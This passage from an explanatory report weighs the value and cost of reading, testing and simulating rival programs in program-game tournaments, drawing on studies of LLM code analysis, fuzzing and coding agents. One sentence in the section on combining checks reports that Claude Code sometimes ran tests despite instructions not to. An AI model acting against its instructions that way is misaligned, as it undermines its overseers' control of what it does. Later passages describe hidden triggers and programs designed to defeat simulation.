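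The model that weighs all this evidence may trust reassuring results too easily. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave models C and C++ functions along with notes from a program analyzer, some deliberately false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the models' detection rate for vulnerable functions by up to 19 percentage points. When a note falsely reported that a check was missing, the models usually looked for the check and found it, so these notes never significantly lowered accuracy.

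One DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it was able to spot both.

Rewording the notes as claims to verify raised this model's accuracy when it was given false assurances from 64% to 82% on one set of functions. On another set, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Checking each note in a separate call, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, raised accuracy from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which could also be chance.

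Even a true report of "no defection in 10,000 tests" can be too reassuring. Before passing it to the model that makes the final decision, the player should have a separate call work out which histories the tests could have missed.

### What a check is worth

Suppose that with probability 0.7 the rival cooperates only if the player's program does, and with probability 0.3 it always defects. The table shows the player's average payoff in a one-shot game. The 88% is roughly the best score on Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's SPARC benchmark.

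| What the player does | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defects without checking | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 | 1.0 |
| Cooperates without checking | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 | 2.1 |
| Follows a verdict that is right 88% of the time | 0.7 × (0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1) + 0.3 × (0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0) | 2.196 |
| Follows an exact check | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 | 2.4 |

Reading adds about 0.1 points, and an exact run adds about 0.2 more. The player shouldn't pay more than that for either.

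A player who acts on a verdict that is right with probability *a* earns 0.7 + 1.7*a*. Ignoring the verdict and cooperating earns 2.1, so the verdict helps only if *a* is above about 82%. Models that read code without running it can fall below this threshold. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), models that judged security fixes this way agreed with the test results 76% to 81% of the time.

The value of a reader's verdicts also depends on which mistakes it makes. Mistaking a conditional cooperator for a defector loses 2 points, while the opposite mistake loses 1. If a reader is right 88% of the time, its verdicts are worth 0.18 points when all its errors are missed defectors, but only 0.06 when they are all false alarms.

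The reading also shows where a run would be most useful. After the verdict "defects", there is still a 24% chance that the rival would have cooperated, and an exact run is worth 0.48 points. After "cooperates", the verdict is wrong less than 6% of the time, and a run is worth 0.06 points. With these payoffs, a player who can make only a few runs should use them on rivals judged "defects". If being exploited meant losing 10 points instead of getting 0, a run would be worth more after "cooperates" (0.61 points) than after "defects" (still 0.48).

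These values grow in proportion to the stakes and to the number of matches where the player uses the verdict. If a point is worth 5 cents, an exact check is worth 1.5 cents for one match and $15 for a thousand matches against the same program. That would pay for 15 minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. But any mistake in the verdict is repeated each time the player uses it, so a player who relies on one reading that is 88% likely to be right has a 12% chance of being wrong in all thousand matches.

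In a repeated game, checking whether the rival always defects is hardly worthwhile, because a player using Tit for Tat finds out in the first round and loses only 1 point. After a trigger, a player who keeps cooperating can lose 3 points in every later round, so most of the budget should go towards finding triggers.

The player can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop testing. By the rule of three, if 1,000 tests drawn from likely matches show no defection, the rival defects in at most about 0.3% of such matches. A defection can lose the player at most 300 points over a hundred rounds, so the average loss is at most about 0.9 points per match. Another 1,000 clean tests would lower this limit to 0.45. The player should stop when the next reduction is worth less than the budget the tests would use. The limit covers only matches like those tested, so unresolved conditions need a separate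 decision.

These calculations assume the rival's program is fixed. If its author can adapt to how often players check, simulating it may bring no net benefit, as in the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues studied.

### What each check costs

Nearly all the cost figures come from ordinary software, which is much larger than a game strategy. For reading, *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (2026) gives the price of using a model and a program analyzer to work out how a codebase implements its security features. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) reports on a fuzzer for machine-learning libraries that calls a model in every round. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) introduces Gordian, a system that calls a model only for code the solver can't handle, and compares it with ConcoLLMic. For human effort, *Reducing False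 Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) compares people and models at sorting real warnings from false ones.

| Check | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a codebase with a low-priced model | About $0.005 | *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* |
| Having a model find an input for one path | 12 to 347 seconds, depending on the model | Wang and colleagues |
| Starting a sandbox | About 6 ms for a process, 300 ms for Docker | Wang and Zheng |
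| Fuzzing the programs in DARPA's contest three times | 8,906 processor-hours | *SoK* |
| Fuzzing with a model in every round | 24 seconds a round, $0.39 per bug found | *May the Feedback Be with You!* |
| Testing one program with CrossHair's solver | 13 seconds on average | Wang and colleagues |
| Solver with a model for the hard parts | 0.32 million tokens a run, against 3.07 million for ConcoLLMic | *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* |
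| Judging one warning | 10 to 20 minutes by hand, 2 to 110 seconds by model | *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* |

A player could run about 45,000 plain tests on a game strategy in the time a model takes for one round of fuzzing. The solver CrossHair tested a whole program faster than 13 of the 14 models could find an input for a single path. But CrossHair reached its 600-second limit on the path that took o4-mini longest, at 361 seconds. It therefore makes sense to use plain tests and the solver first, and a model when they get stuck.

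Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, studied 200 records of AI agents searching for vulnerabilities and found that higher spending did not consistently bring more success. Giving two agents commands for saving and reusing evidence cut the cost by 18% for one and 24% for the other without lowering their success rates. A player can do the same by keeping every tested history and unresolved condition in one file.

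### Whether combining checks helps

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents fix 200 real software bugs, once with permission to run tests and once without. This is the clearest case in which running code barely helped. The table shows averages per bug.

| Agent | Fixed without running | Fixed with running | Tokens without | Tokens with | Minutes without | Minutes with |
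|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 63.5% | 65.5% | 66,000 | 163,000 | 9 | 19 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 73.5% | 74.0% | 474,000 | 509,000 | 11 | 11 |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder 32B) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 153,000 | 302,000 | 8 | 19 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite its instructions. But when the researchers blocked test commands on half the bugs, it still fixed 63 out of 100, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely.

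Claude Code and Codex chose their own tests, and those tests missed 81% to 100% of the bugs that the agents failed to fix. The same problem can arise in repeated games, where a model has to choose which histories to test. It doesn't arise when a player in a one-shot program game runs the rival on the player's own source, because the player knows that this is the input that matters.

Running code helped far more in *LOHRE* (2026), which describes a system that reconstructs a program's data types. A model guesses the types, and the system tests the guesses by running the program. On one benchmark, the system recovered the structure of 58% of the types with these tests and 19% without them. Showing the model complete records of the runs instead of short summaries lowered its accuracy. A player should likewise report the history and the move that broke the rule, not the log of the whole match.

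In DARPA's contest, fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted bugs, and six systems that combined it with language models each found 7 to 16 that it had missed. The models helped with inputs in complicated formats and with conditions that involved text patterns or compression. But the combined systems also missed some bugs that plain fuzzing found, often because of mundane faults such as running out of memory. Neither approach found the bugs behind several steps of encryption, which suggests that hashed triggers would defeat both.

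A later system, *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), found 36 of 40 bugs from the contest's final for about $45 per challenge. Claude Code, without special tools for the task, found 26. In *EchoFuzz* (2026), a smart contract fuzzer with a language model found 50% and 103% more vulnerabilities than two versions without one.

Detecting malicious packages is closer to judging a rival, because the people who write them are trying to deceive. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors on 6,420 malicious JavaScript packages and 7,288 harmless ones. IntelGuard, which uses a language model, caught 94% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless ones. A tool that monitors packages as they run caught 95% of the malicious packages but wrongly flagged about 64% of the harmless ones. In the one-shot example above, a check with that many false alarms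 would be worth nothing. Suspicious activity during a run is much weaker evidence than a recorded defection.

Testing and reading can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *R2E-Gym* (2025) compares them as ways to choose among several proposed bug fixes. Tests can't separate two fixes that pass the same number of them, and for some bugs up to 10% of model-written tests favored wrong fixes over right ones. Models that only read the fixes can rank them more finely but may rely on superficial signs. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), using both methods led to better choices.

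### The organizer's budget

A tournament organizer has to run every pair of programs, and *n* programs make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of entries. If each program has a limit of 10 seconds per pairing, the 210 pairings of the 2013 tournament could take up to 70 minutes on a single processor. With the same limit, 200 programs could take more than four and a half days, and 1,000 programs almost four months.

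This takes far longer if language models revise their programs between rounds. *CodeClash* involved only eight models, but its tournaments took 75 minutes each on average, or 2,100 hours in all, and most of that time was spent waiting for the models.

Some checks look at one program at a time, such as screening for forbidden imports, testing whether the program is deterministic, and comparing it with known strategies. The number of these checks grows only in proportion to the number of programs. If players can study the entries between rounds, the organizer can run these checks once and publish the results. With 200 programs, each type of check would run 200 times, instead of 39,800 times if all 200 players checked every rival themselves.

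A short time limit also favors FairBots with a larger ε, although they cooperate more often with defectors. If the limit allows only ten runs in a chain, two FairBots with ε = 0.05 would each cooperate only 40% of the time, compared with 89% for ε = 0.2.

A shared limit also lets a program block simulation. A comment on the forum post *reformalizing pd* proposes a program that is too tangled to understand by reading and uses every computing step it has. A rival with the same limit can't simulate this program to the end and still have time to respond. The 9-second wait in Quinn's 2013 entry was a simpler version of this trick. An organizer can defeat both by giving each simulation an allowance separate from that of the program requesting it, and capping the total for the match.

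Very tight time limits favor programs that read their opponent's code. Filan entered a tournament of short programs in which the organizers disqualified slow ones. A few players still wrote clever programs, but Filan thought that for the rest, a fairly simple analysis of the opponent's code was better than nothing.
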